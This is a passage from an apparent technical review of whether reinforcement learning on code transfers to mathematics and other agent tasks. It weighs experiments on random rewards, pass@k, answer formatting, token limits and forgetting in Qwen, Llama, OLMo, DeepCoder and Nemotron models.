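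Those figures reproduce the starting score, since 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4. If every answer had switched to code and the two accuracy rates had stayed fixed, the score would have reached 60.9%. That gain of 11.5 points is only about half of the coin-toss gain, so the rest needs another cause. One possible cause is that the starting score was unusually low for this model. The untrained model scored 68.8% when Shao and colleagues replaced its standard instructions with a passage of Latin filler text, though other random text did not always help.

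According to Shao and colleagues' revised paper, random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction because of clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%, but for a token at 90% the limit would be 108%, so clipping can't stop it from rising. Common behaviors therefore tend to become more common, including one that happened to be useful in this model.

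Later work challenged the result on two grounds. First, it mostly did not hold for other model families. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under random rewards. Second, the model may have memorized the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, cites a study that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On AIME 2025, which is too recent to have been in the training data, Shao and colleagues' weak and spurious rewards changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

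Memorization can't fully explain the gains, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and saved versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. For versions from early in pretraining, even correct rewards did little. For later versions, correct rewards worked but random ones still had only a weak effect. Random rewards produced large gains only after the developers had switched to mid-training, a late stage with more curated, task-focused material.

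Mao and colleagues then trained two versions of the model, from just before and just after that switch, on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. When the rollouts came from the later version, that version gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, while the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the training data and rewards were identical, the difference must lie in the starting model. Even in a model that responds to random rewards, gains vary widely between runs. Their most dramatic result, a rise from 13.5% to 80.0%, is the best of 16 runs in a condition where the average gain was 4.5 points.

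None of these experiments involved training on programming tasks, but they suggest a control that coding experiments need. If a coding run raises a Qwen model's mathematics score, researchers should repeat the run with random rewards on the same prompts, and credit the coding practice only with the difference between the two gains. Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero results may also overstate the effect of coding practice, since the Qwen models gained much more in mathematics than the Llama model did.

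### One attempt and many attempts

A higher score on one attempt can mean that a model solves new problems, or that it solves the same problems more often. The table shows a model's chance of solving each of four invented problems in a single attempt.

| Problem | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 50% |
| C | 2% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 0% |
| Average in one attempt (pass@1) | 15.5% | 35% |
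| Average in 256 attempts (pass@256) | 74.9% | 50% |

Pass@1 more than doubles. But with 256 attempts, the starting model almost certainly solves A, B and C, because even a problem it solves 2% of the time has less than a 1% chance of going unsolved in all 256. After training, the model solves A and B reliably but no longer solves C. If C had stayed at 2%, pass@256 would have barely changed. Only progress on D would have raised it noticeably.

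Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. RL-trained models did better when given a few attempts, but their starting models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. In one mathematics run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Two models trained on code, including DeepCoder-14B, followed the same trend on coding benchmarks, where passing every test by luck is close to impossible. Lucky guesses are more likely in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the starting model's reasoning on the hardest primary-school problems it solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems.

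With distillation, by contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts. This fits the idea that a model needs a source of new methods, and that a reward of 0 or 1 provides very few.

Yue and colleagues mostly tested models on the kind of task the models had been trained on. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, extends the argument to a different subject by testing 20 released models on physics after RL mostly on mathematics. He splits each gain into finishing (answering before the token limit), reliability (being right after finishing) and reach. Reach counts the trained model's successes on problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same count with the two models swapped.

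In the 16 models whose starting versions nearly always finished, reliability added an average of 3.2 points in physics and finishing added 0.2. In the other four, finishing added 7.8 points and reliability added 0.2. Reach added an average of 0.3 points across all 20 models, and never more than 2.1 on any of four physics and mathematics test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model had solved. About five (3.5%) held up when he resampled or read the answers.

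Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a problem is beyond a model's ability, so this test should overstate how many new problems training lets the model solve. The small numbers are more convincing as a result. An equivalent study of code-trained models would be valuable and would need no new training.

The pass@k argument concerns where the ability came from and is little guide to how useful the training was. A user who gets one answer benefits greatly when the chance that it is correct rises from 2% to 50%, and few people would sort through 256 proofs to find the good one.

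### Evidence that training can add ability

Some later runs did raise pass@k. In *Where and What to Reward?*, the trained models still led after 32 attempts at AIME, scoring 38.9% with mathematics training and 36.7% with chat training, against 33.3% for the starting model. These are leads of only five and three problems out of 90, and on the 2026 exam alone the starting model beat both. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that during RL on a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper calls the early phase an expansion of the model's reasoning, but attributes it to patterns that pretraining had left dormant, which is close to what others mean by elicitation.

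*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method gives the model teacher guidance on problems near or beyond its limits, then uses RL to consolidate what the model learned. This is a practical way past the limit Yue and colleagues described, but it doesn't show that rewards alone could exceed that limit.

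Tool use is a more promising place to look for new ability, because an agent can learn something in one step that it needs for the next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search for information. On questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 within 64 attempts, up from 77 before training. On MATH-500, without tools, the model solved 84 of 100 both before and after training.

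Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL enlarges what agents can do. Their trained agent solved five questions that the starting model never did and failed on one that the starting model had solved, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if training had made no difference. Their analysis also found that training mainly shifted the agent toward strategies it already used.

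Longer training may matter too. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short run mainly taught formatting, but 2,000 further steps raised accuracy under lenient scoring from 30.0% to 40.8%, a gain that formatting can't explain. However, the starting model could already solve all 29 problems that training fixed if given 64 attempts at each.

Other results suggest that the choice of training data does matter. Cheng and colleagues found that improving at logic, simulation and table problems required training on those kinds of problems. *Where and What to Reward?* reports the same for conversation, with the chat-trained copy winning 61.2% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons and the mathematics-trained copy 29.9%. Training data seems to be interchangeable only for mathematics and short coding problems, both of which pretraining covers heavily.

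The effect of reinforcement learning depends on the starting model. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter instruct models on the same mathematics tasks. Qwen's score on MATH rose by 9.7 points and Llama's by 1.1, although they had started only 3.4 points apart. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's HumanEval score changed by less than 2 points regardless of the training data.

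A proponent of this view would reply that Llama had less hidden ability to bring out. That may be right, but the theory then risks explaining every result after the fact, because any gain can be taken as evidence of hidden ability and any lack of gain as evidence that there was none. Testing the theory requires a measure of hidden ability taken before training. Ordinary accuracy isn't enough, since Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo-2 that both scored 3.5% before training and then reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. Scores over many attempts are a better candidate.

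### A gain that shrinks with further training

If RL mostly brings out ability a model already has, the first stage of training should help most and later stages less. *Where and What to Reward?* tested this by following one RL stage with another on different prompts. The first stage added 6 to 8 points on MATH500 and about 24 to 26 on HumanEval. The second added 0.4 to 3.4 points on MATH500 and changed HumanEval by −1.9 to +3.1 points. The gains also came quickly, with the model reaching 76.4% on MATH500 and 83.5% on HumanEval after training on 1,000 chat prompts instead of 5,000, with a quarter as many updates.

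Shao and colleagues saw the same thing in two Qwen instruct models. Both had already been through RL, and further RL barely improved them, even with correct rewards. The effect isn't universal, since a Llama model with earlier RL still made small gains on MATH.

For coding RL, this view predicts large gains in mathematics when the starting model is a base model and small gains when it is a model already trained to reason. That matches the contrast between the Absolute Zero base models and the reasoning models that Kwan and colleagues trained. The view also implies that a developer can't use the gains from a first coding run to predict the gains from later runs.

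A model can stop making these gains in one kind of work and still be able to make them in another. Qwen3.5-4B already scored 85% on AIME 2025 before Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained it on games. Its average over seven recent mathematics competitions was 78.6% before the training and 78.4% after, while its Reasoning Gym score rose by 7 points. Mehta and colleagues' model also had room to improve at long tasks, even though it had already been trained on software.

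## Why the experiments disagree about mathematics

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters on the same programming problems. On MATH500, the base model's score fell from 56.4% to 50.8%, while the instruct model's rose from 69.0% to 72.0%. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out ability a model already has, the base model should have improved more. Research groups also disagree about DeepCoder-14B, which its developers trained on code alone. It scored higher in mathematics than its starting model in Chen and colleagues' comparison, but lower in Hu and colleagues'.

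Differences in design could explain much of the disagreement. The experiments used different starting models, and only some trained on mathematics before code. They also required different answer formats and set different token limits for the test.

### One set of problems, two starting models

The table gives Li and colleagues' scores outside coding, in percent, before and after 240 steps of coding RL.

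| Test | Task | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 56.4 → 50.8 | 69.0 → 72.0 |
| AIME 2024 | Harder competition mathematics | 10.0 → 6.7 | 13.3 → 16.7 |
| CountDown | Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 1.05 → 0.04 | 24.4 → 22.6 |
| Knights-and-Knaves | Working out who is lying | 17.9 → 13.9 | 10.1 → 17.6 |
| Zebra | Logic grids | 0.3 → 31.2 | 31.5 → 32.1 |

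The evidence for a contrast in mathematics is weaker than it looks. The two MATH500 changes amount to 28 and 15 problems out of 500. If we treat the runs as independent, each change has a standard error of about 3 points, so neither is conclusive. The 8.6-point gap between them is about twice its standard error, which is better evidence that the two models responded differently. Each AIME change is a single problem, and AIME scores are so noisy here that one puzzle-trained model scores 20.0% in one of the paper's tables and 10.0% in another, with the same prompt.

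The choice of checkpoint matters too. Li and colleagues planned 15 passes through the code problems, and the 240-step checkpoint comes after about two and a half. In an appendix that follows the runs over time, they report that training harmed mathematics in both models, more so in the base model. The instruct model's 3-point gain may therefore have been temporary.

The Zebra score is the oddest in the table, because programming practice can't have taught the base model to solve a third of the logic puzzles from nothing. The base model could probably solve some of them before training but didn't present its answers in a form the scoring program could read. After coding RL, it scored about the same as the instruct model, which had scored 31.5% without any code practice. Training on mathematics problems alone also raised the base model's score to 21.5%. Coding RL seems to have fixed the answer-format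 problem on Zebra, but it may have caused the same problem on MATH500.

### Lost mathematics or lost formatting

This is close to Li and colleagues' own explanation. They looked at the base model's answers after training and concluded that the rigid structure of the code data had made its output less flexible. Its answers to other kinds of question became inconsistent in format, and the scoring program often couldn't extract them. This account is plausible because the MATH500 prompt asks for a final answer in a box, inside a pair of tags, while the reward in training depended only on whether the model's code passed its tests. An instruct model has already learned to follow such formatting requests, so its formatting is less likely to suffer.

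Li and colleagues also trained the base model on mixtures of data, and the results allow a test that the paper doesn't include. If coding RL damages mathematical ability, adding code to the mixture should lower the MATH500 score whatever else the mixture contains. If coding RL mainly disturbs the answer format, including some mathematics in the mixture should prevent the drop.

| Other training data | MATH500 without code | MATH500 with code | Difference |
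|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4 | 50.8 | −5.6 |
| Puzzles | 67.6 | 60.6 | −7.0 |
| Mathematics | 72.0 | 69.6 | −2.4 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 72.8 | 73.6 | +0.8 |

The large losses occur only where the model practised no mathematics, as we would expect if it had lost formatting rather than ability. But practising mathematics would offset a loss of ability too. The runs with mathematics also allowed answers of 8,192 tokens during training, twice the limit for code or puzzles alone, so the longer limit, rather than the practice, might have prevented the large losses.

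Changing the prompt format alone can sharply lower a model's mathematics score. Li and colleagues took an instruct model trained on Knights-and-Knaves puzzles and changed only the template, the fixed text placed around each question. The model scored 73.2% on MATH500 with the template from training and 1.8% with the usual Qwen template. That 71-point gap is more than twelve times the loss they found after coding RL, and it can't be due to forgotten mathematics because the same model took both tests.

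The template experiment also shows that base models are not always the fragile ones. The base model trained on the same puzzles scored between 68.4% and 72.8% on MATH500 with all three templates, but its score on simple Python tasks ranged from 3.0% to 64.4%. It is hard to predict which combination of model, template and test will fail.

Li and colleagues don't report how many of the lost answers contained correct mathematics, so the format explanation remains unconfirmed. That number matters because lenient scoring removed most of the mathematics gain in Wei and colleagues' bug-repair experiment. Rescoring Li and colleagues' answers leniently could settle the question without new training.

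The CountDown results don't support either side. The base model's score fell to 0.04% both after coding RL and after training on ordinary mathematics problems. Even before either kind of training, the model had rarely managed to use every number exactly once.

### Mathematics before code

Format probably doesn't explain the results for Chen and colleagues' models, because they had already learned to box their answers during an earlier stage of mathematics RL. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model.

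| Stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled starting model | 55.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| After mathematics RL | 65.9 | 52.5 | 44.4 | 37.6 |
| After coding RL | 66.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 44.1 |

The mathematics stage added 10.4 points on AIME 2024 and 6.8 on LiveCodeBench v5, a transfer ratio of 0.65 (6.8 ÷ 10.4). The coding stage added 7.4 points on LiveCodeBench v5 and 1.0 on AIME 2024, a ratio of 0.14 (1.0 ÷ 7.4).

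The second ratio could easily be zero. Chen and colleagues gave the model 64 attempts at each AIME problem, so the standard error is about 0.7 points for each AIME 2024 score and about 1 point for the difference between two scores. On AIME 2025, the model lost 0.8 points in the coding stage, which makes the ratio −0.11. The first ratio also depends on which tests are used. It drops to 0.26 with AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench v6, but it stays positive with every pairing of tests.

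The two stages started from different points, so their results aren't enough to conclude that mathematics helps code but code doesn't help mathematics. The mathematics stage trained a model that had no earlier RL, so it could produce all the improvements that the two subjects share, such as finishing answers and checking steps. The coding stage came afterwards and could add only the improvements that were left.

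DeepCoder-14B offers a rough check, because it began from the same starting model as Chen and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model but was then trained only on code. In their comparison, which allowed 32,768 tokens per answer, DeepCoder-14B scored 56.1% on AIME 2025, 5.9 points above the starting model's 50.2%. Training on mathematics alone added 13.2 points to the same starting model, and training on code after mathematics added just 0.5. We would expect this pattern if training on code produces part of the same improvement as training on mathematics.

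The pattern is weaker on AIME 2024. DeepCoder-14B gained 1.3 points, compared with 6.9 for mathematics training, and training on code after mathematics lowered the score by 0.9 points. The starting model's score also comes from its own developers, while Chen and colleagues measured DeepCoder's themselves. The two groups used different problems and training recipes, so this isn't a controlled comparison of training order.

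Chen and colleagues report that coding RL reached a much higher LiveCodeBench score when it started from a mathematics-trained model than when it didn't, but they published only coding accuracy for the run without mathematics. That run's AIME scores would show directly how much mathematics improves when code comes first.

### Eight later stages

Wang and colleagues, from the same group at Nvidia, repeated the sequence with stronger models and added a final bug-repair stage. The table compares their results with the earlier ones. The in-domain gain is the improvement on LiveCodeBench v5 for coding stages and on SWE-bench Verified for repair stages. The "unified" model can answer with or without long reasoning.

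| Model and stage | In-domain gain | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 7B, code | +7.4 | 65.9 → 66.9 | 52.5 → 51.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, 14B, code | +2.5 | 76.6 → 75.7 | 63.4 → 63.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, 8B, code | +3.1 | 90.2 → 88.3 | 80.2 → 81.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, 8B unified, code | +4.7 | 90.2 → 89.1 | 81.9 → 80.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, 14B, code | +2.8 | 90.4 → 90.4 | 83.3 → 83.5 |
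| Wang and colleagues, 8B, repair | +5.2 | 88.3 → 88.8 | 81.8 → 81.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, 8B unified, repair | +5.6 | 89.1 → 89.5 | 80.5 → 80.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, 14B, repair | +3.5 | 90.4 → 89.7 | 83.5 → 83.3 |

The ten changes in AIME score after coding stages average −0.3 points. Each has an error of about 1 point, so no single change means much, but the average has an error of only about 0.3. The typical effect therefore probably lies between a loss of 0.9 points and a gain of 0.3. The six changes after repair average −0.1. Coding RL at this stage therefore has little effect on mathematics.

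Wang and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model had little room left to improve, since mathematics RL itself added only about a point on each AIME test. Chen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, in the first row, had more room, and more mathematics practice could apparently still help it when more code practice did not. After a final round of mathematics, it scored 69.0% and 53.6% on the two AIME tests, about 2 points higher than after the coding stage. Another table in the paper lists those scores under mathematics-only training, so the exact gain from the last round is uncertain.

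The starting model also affects transfer from mathematics to code. Mathematics RL added 5.5 to 6.8 points on LiveCodeBench v5 in Chen and colleagues' models, but changed scores by +2.2, +0.4 and −0.1 points in Wang and colleagues' models. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to their models' stronger general reasoning before this stage of training. Much of the transfer seems to depend on how much a model has left to learn, rather than on the two subjects themselves.

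The order of training alone can't explain the lack of improvement, because coding RL also failed to help some strong models that hadn't done mathematics RL. In the *Falcon-H1R* ablations, coding RL left a reasoning model's mathematics score flat, although mathematics RL could still raise it. That model had already learned much of its mathematical reasoning through SFT. Whether coding RL improves mathematics seems to depend on how well the model already reasons when coding RL begins, regardless of which kind of training taught it to reason.

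### The limit on answer length

None of this explains why DeepCoder-14B's scores dropped slightly in Hu and colleagues' tests, both in mathematics and, more surprisingly, in code. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the model scored 4.8 points higher than its starting model on LiveCodeBench v5. Since DeepCoder-14B was trained on code, its apparent decline in code suggests a problem with Hu and colleagues' test.

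The obvious difference between the experiments is the token limit. Hu and colleagues allowed about 16,000 tokens per answer, half as many as Chen and colleagues did. Reasoning models often need more than 16,000 tokens for hard problems, and an answer that reaches the limit before its conclusion counts as wrong.

An invented example shows how the limit can reverse a result. Suppose coding RL raises a model's accuracy on finished answers from 85% to 88% but also makes its answers longer. Under a tight limit, 80% of its answers finish before training and 70% afterwards:

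- before: 0.80 × 85% = 68.0%
- after: 0.70 × 88% = 61.6%

Under a generous limit, 98% of responses finish both before and after training, and the score rises 2.9 points, from 83.3% to 86.2%. Under a tighter limit, the same training appears to lower the score by 6.4 points.

These proportions are realistic. Wang and colleagues found that small and medium-sized models often left 15% to 20% of their AIME answers unfinished after SFT, even with a limit of 32,000 tokens. When mathematics RL began with a limit of 24,000 tokens, 30% to 50% of answers were unfinished, and about 100 training steps reduced the share on the training problems to around 15%. Their coding stage, by contrast, made the model's reasoning on programming problems much longer. They tested with a limit of 64,000 tokens, which gave the longer reasoning room to finish, but the same stage might have looked harmful with a limit of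 16,000.

Hu and colleagues' scores also hint that the losses in mathematics are related to answer length. DeepCoder-14B lost 1.3 points on average across four mathematics tests, but only 0.4 on GSM8K, whose primary-school problems need only short answers. Its scores on the other three tests, which need longer answers, must therefore have fallen by more than 1.3 points on average.

But the limit on answer length doesn't always make code training look worse. The smaller DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview improved at mathematics in the same tests. If training teaches a small model to stop repeating itself, a tight limit will exaggerate the gain. The limit also doesn't easily explain why the code-trained copy in Hu and colleagues' controlled experiment did worse on GSM8K. Running each model and its starting model at several limits, and publishing the share of answers that finish, would show how much the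 limit matters in both cases. Until that is done, truncation remains a likely but unconfirmed explanation of the DeepCoder-14B result.

The limit on response length during training also matters. When Chen and colleagues began mathematics RL with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, their 7-billion-parameter model first got worse as it learned to shorten its reasoning, and it took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover. After they raised the limit to 16,000 tokens, its AIME 2024 score rose from 55% to 62% within 500 steps. Hu and colleagues' controlled runs had a similar limit and lasted only 625 steps, so they may have ended before the model could recover from a similar decline. However, the copy they trained on mathematics improved, so the limit can't be the whole reason that the copy they trained on code did not.

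Developers also have to decide how to treat training answers that are cut off at the token limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared penalizing these answers with leaving them out of the update. Leaving them out helped at limits of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, made little difference at 24,000, and could do harm at 32,000. Two coding runs on the same problems may therefore teach a model quite different habits about when to stop, and those habits carry over to mathematics.

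Changes in answer length can produce gains that look like transfer from an unrelated subject. Before training their models on mathematics and code, Wang and colleagues trained them on human preferences, using prompts that excluded mathematics and competitive programming. LiveCodeBench v5 scores rose by 9 to 11 points, two to four times as much as in the later coding stage, and AIME 2025 scores rose by 0.7 to 3.5 points. Wang and colleagues attribute these gains to less wordy and less repetitive answers.

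### Why later training doesn't erase mathematics

It is still surprising that training on thousands of programming problems barely changed the mathematics scores in the stage-by-stage experiments. Neural networks that learn tasks one after another often lose the ability to do the earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues used the usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting away from the model's earlier predictions.

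The closest controlled evidence comes from training on mathematics instead of code. Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned from a stronger model's written reasoning through supervised fine-tuning, and another learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning.

| Test | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
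| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (detecting made-up content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies improved greatly in mathematics, but only the SFT copy got worse on other tasks. Some of that decline is probably another formatting failure. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing should score far more than the SFT copy's 2.3%. The loss on LiveCodeBench is harder to explain this way, although a model that formats its programs badly would lose points there too.

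The methods differ partly because of how they update a model. Suppose the model gives a token probability p. When SFT includes that token in an example answer, it raises the token's score in proportion to 1 − p, so a token with p = 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. RL reinforces the token only when the model samples it, which happens with probability p, so the average push from those samples is proportional to p × (1 − p) × advantage. For the same token, that is about 0.01 times the advantage. SFT can therefore make a model write in ways it never would have, while RL mostly changes how often the model does things it already does.

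Huan and colleagues measured such changes by recording the model's internal activations on each test, reducing them to two dimensions, and calculating how far the average point had moved. On mathematics it moved 8.5 units after RL and 19.2 after SFT. But on the tests that need little reasoning, the distances were nearly equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though RL raised the average score on those tests and SFT cut it by more than half. The distance therefore doesn't explain why the SFT model forgot the most on those tests. They also found that RL changed the model's word probabilities less than SFT did, which fits the mechanism better.

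RL can still make a model forget when a new reward conflicts with an old one. In Wang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, training on human preferences cut the IFEval score from 66.3% to 45.5%, because people don't always prefer the answer that follows every instruction exactly. Mathematics and code conflict much less, because both reward a correct final result after careful reasoning, and their prompts rarely look alike. Wang and colleagues give this overlap in rewards as one reason that their later training stages did so little damage.

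SFT doesn't always cause forgetting. The mathematics score of Wei and colleagues' SFT model did not fall under lenient scoring. No experiment covered here repeats Huan and colleagues' comparison using code as the training subject, so we can only guess how much of the difference carries over to code.

A newer Nvidia model is a partial test of coding RL without an earlier stage of mathematics RL. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, relied on SFT to teach mathematics to a model with 30 billion parameters. They then ran RL on instruction following, science questions and tool use. Some of this training shortened the model's reasoning and weakened its mathematics, so they repaired the damage with on-policy distillation. In this method, the model writes its own answer and a teacher model scores every token:

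token advantage = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is ln 2 = +0.69, and training makes that token more likely. The mathematics teacher was the same model before any RL. In a comparison using only mathematics prompts, this method raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, while ordinary GRPO reached 91.0% after 25 steps.

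The coding and repair stages came later, and the finished model scored 92.4%. Yang and colleagues don't report mathematics scores immediately before and after the coding stage, so a small loss followed by a recovery is possible, though a lasting loss of several points is unlikely. The damage they had to repair came from training the model to reason more briefly, which happened before any coding RL.

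### The explanations that survive

The starting model accounts for more of the disagreement than anything else. Distilled models with no RL of their own seem able to gain several points in mathematics from RL on code, as DeepCoder-14B did on AIME 2025, while models that already reason well gain almost nothing. The order of training matters for the same reason, since a distilled model that has been through a stage of mathematics RL already reasons well and has little left to gain from code. This does not explain why some mathematics scores fall.

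Measurement problems better explain the drops in mathematics scores. Formatting probably caused much of the base model's loss in Li and colleagues' experiment, and the token limit probably caused much of DeepCoder-14B's loss in Hu and colleagues'. Neither explanation is proven, because nobody has published scores for the base model that are lenient about formatting, or reported how often DeepCoder-14B finished its answers within the limit. Still, none of these results shows that reinforcement learning on code damages a model's mathematical ability. Models that could already format their answers and had plenty of tokens to finish them lost a fraction of a point on average.

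An affordable experiment with a distilled 7-billion-parameter model would settle most of this disagreement. One copy of the model would train on code and then mathematics, and another on mathematics and then code, with the same number of steps in each stage. Both would take the same mathematics tests after every stage, with lenient scoring and at several token limits. If code training adds several points to the mathematics scores when it comes first and none when it comes second, training on the two subjects teaches overlapping skills. If it adds nothing in either position, DeepCoder's gain came from something else in its training.

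## Whether training on software improves other agent work

Practice at repairing software might help with other agent work, because both require many steps and the use of tools. An agent handling a refund, for example, has to question the customer, find the order, apply the shop's rules and change a record, and one wrong step can spoil the result. The Surge AI studies don't settle whether software practice helps. Mehta and colleagues tested their code-trained model only on coding and terminal work, and Ritchie and colleagues trained on office work and tested on code. The other evidence comes from one small-scale run, two laboratory reports that disagree, and several studies of agents that never worked on software.

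Three tool-use benchmarks come up repeatedly. In τ²-Bench, the agent does customer service for an airline, a shop or a phone company, and a second model plays the customer. MCP-Universe tests agents on real services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs to offer tools to models. MCP-Mark is a stress test for agents using the same protocol, with tasks that include managing GitHub projects and controlling a web browser.

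In these tests, a customer-service agent has to choose the right function from many narrow ones and fill in its arguments exactly while holding a conversation. Software work rarely requires this, because a code agent can do almost everything by composing shell commands.

### One model trained only on software

In the most direct test, *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) trained Qwen3-32B with RL on about 4,500 bug-fixing tasks for 125 steps, then evaluated the model on three kinds of work not included in that training.

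| Benchmark | Type of work | Tasks | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software issues | 500 | 24.4 | 39.4 | +15.0 | – |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 80 | 13.75 | 16.25 | +2.5 | 0.17 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Searching a fixed set of documents | 830 | 18.1 | 19.4 | +1.3 | 0.09 |
| WebArena | Shopping, posting and editing on websites | 812 | 15.8 | 17.0 | +1.2 | 0.08 |

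Every score rose slightly. The trained model solved two more tasks on Terminal-Bench. On the search and website tests together, it solved about 21 more of 1,642 tasks, a gain of 1.3 percentage points with a standard error of about the same size (treating the two models' results as independent). The true gain could be zero or nearly 4 points. It is very unlikely to be 10, so at least for this model and this amount of training, we can rule out that software practice is nearly as good as practising the task itself.

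The agent's behaviour changed more clearly than its success rate. During training, it went from about 3 searches per attempt to 4, and from 18 turns to 25. Its average number of turns also rose from 3.7 to 4.6 on BrowseComp-Plus, where there was no code to search. A working habit seemed to carry over, as Mehta and colleagues would predict, but the agent didn't answer many more questions. Searching more helps only if the agent can identify what to look for and recognize it, and bug fixing may not teach those skills for general research.

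*ReTerm* (2026) reports somewhat more favourable results with a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. After training on terminal work, the model gained 13 to 16 points on three terminal and repository benchmarks, and the paper reports improvement beyond such tests. The additional tests included SpreadsheetBench Verified, which involves formulas and complicated tables. This is real office work, but an agent can do much of it by writing short programs, so it is close to what the model practised.

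### Xiaomi and DeepSeek disagree

The two largest experiments had conflicting results. Xiaomi reports in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* that large-scale RL for its code agent also improved performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning, and concludes that agent training teaches ways of solving problems that transfer broadly. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that RL limited to code and search did not improve scores on τ²-Bench, MCP-Mark or MCP-Universe. It also reports that RL on synthetic general tasks improved all three scores substantially.

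DeepSeek built those tasks with another agent. The agent starts with a category such as travel planning, fills a database, and writes functions for querying it. It then proposes a task, along with a program that checks the answer, and gradually makes the task harder. In one example, a customer wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated cities, hotels or restaurants, and the limits for the second day's meals and sightseeing depend on the price of that night's hotel. Finding a valid plan takes a lot of searching, but a program can check one quickly. DeepSeek kept 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments, dropping any that its model failed in all 100 attempts.

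The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the experiments differ in almost every respect that matters.

| | Xiaomi | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 309 billion parameters | 671 billion parameters |
| What the trained model is compared with | The SFT model that its RL began from | The SFT checkpoint of a later model |
| Software training | About 120,000 environments | 24,667 tasks listed for the later model |
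| Other agent training in the run | Unclear | Search |
| Thinking before acting | Not specified | Off in the general-task run |
| Reported effect outside software | Improvement | No improvement on three tool benchmarks |

Xiaomi's claim depends on whether its training run contained only code, which the wording leaves unclear. Xiaomi first credits training on the whole "diverse set" of environments, which includes 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 general ones, but then describes a code agent trained across roughly 120,000 environments. The two rows of code tasks in Xiaomi's list, 90,000 and 30,000, add up to 120,000, so the run probably contained only code. If it also included search and general tasks, the improvement on other agent work would be ordinary in-domain learning.

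To build the final model, Xiaomi trained separate specialists for coding, search, general tool use and other areas, then had one model learn from all of them. It didn't rely on transfer from code here either. The best specialist for BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, came from supervised fine-tuning, not RL. Code training may still have helped, but Xiaomi evidently didn't think it helped enough to skip the other training.

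DeepSeek's negative result has a different weakness, because it compares two models instead of one model before and after RL. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a finished model from September 2025, had RL in code and search. DeepSeek compared it with the SFT checkpoint of its successor, V3.2. That checkpoint had learned from specialist models, including one for general agent tasks. If V3.2-Exp started out worse at tool use than this checkpoint and RL in code and search brought it level, the chart would show no improvement even though the training had worked. We would need V3.2-Exp's scores from just before its RL to know whether this happened.

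DeepSeek's positive result is much better controlled. The general-task run started from the same SFT checkpoint it was compared with and used no other RL data. DeepSeek also says the tools in the benchmarks did not appear in training. So the model learned something general about using unfamiliar tools from a few thousand tasks.

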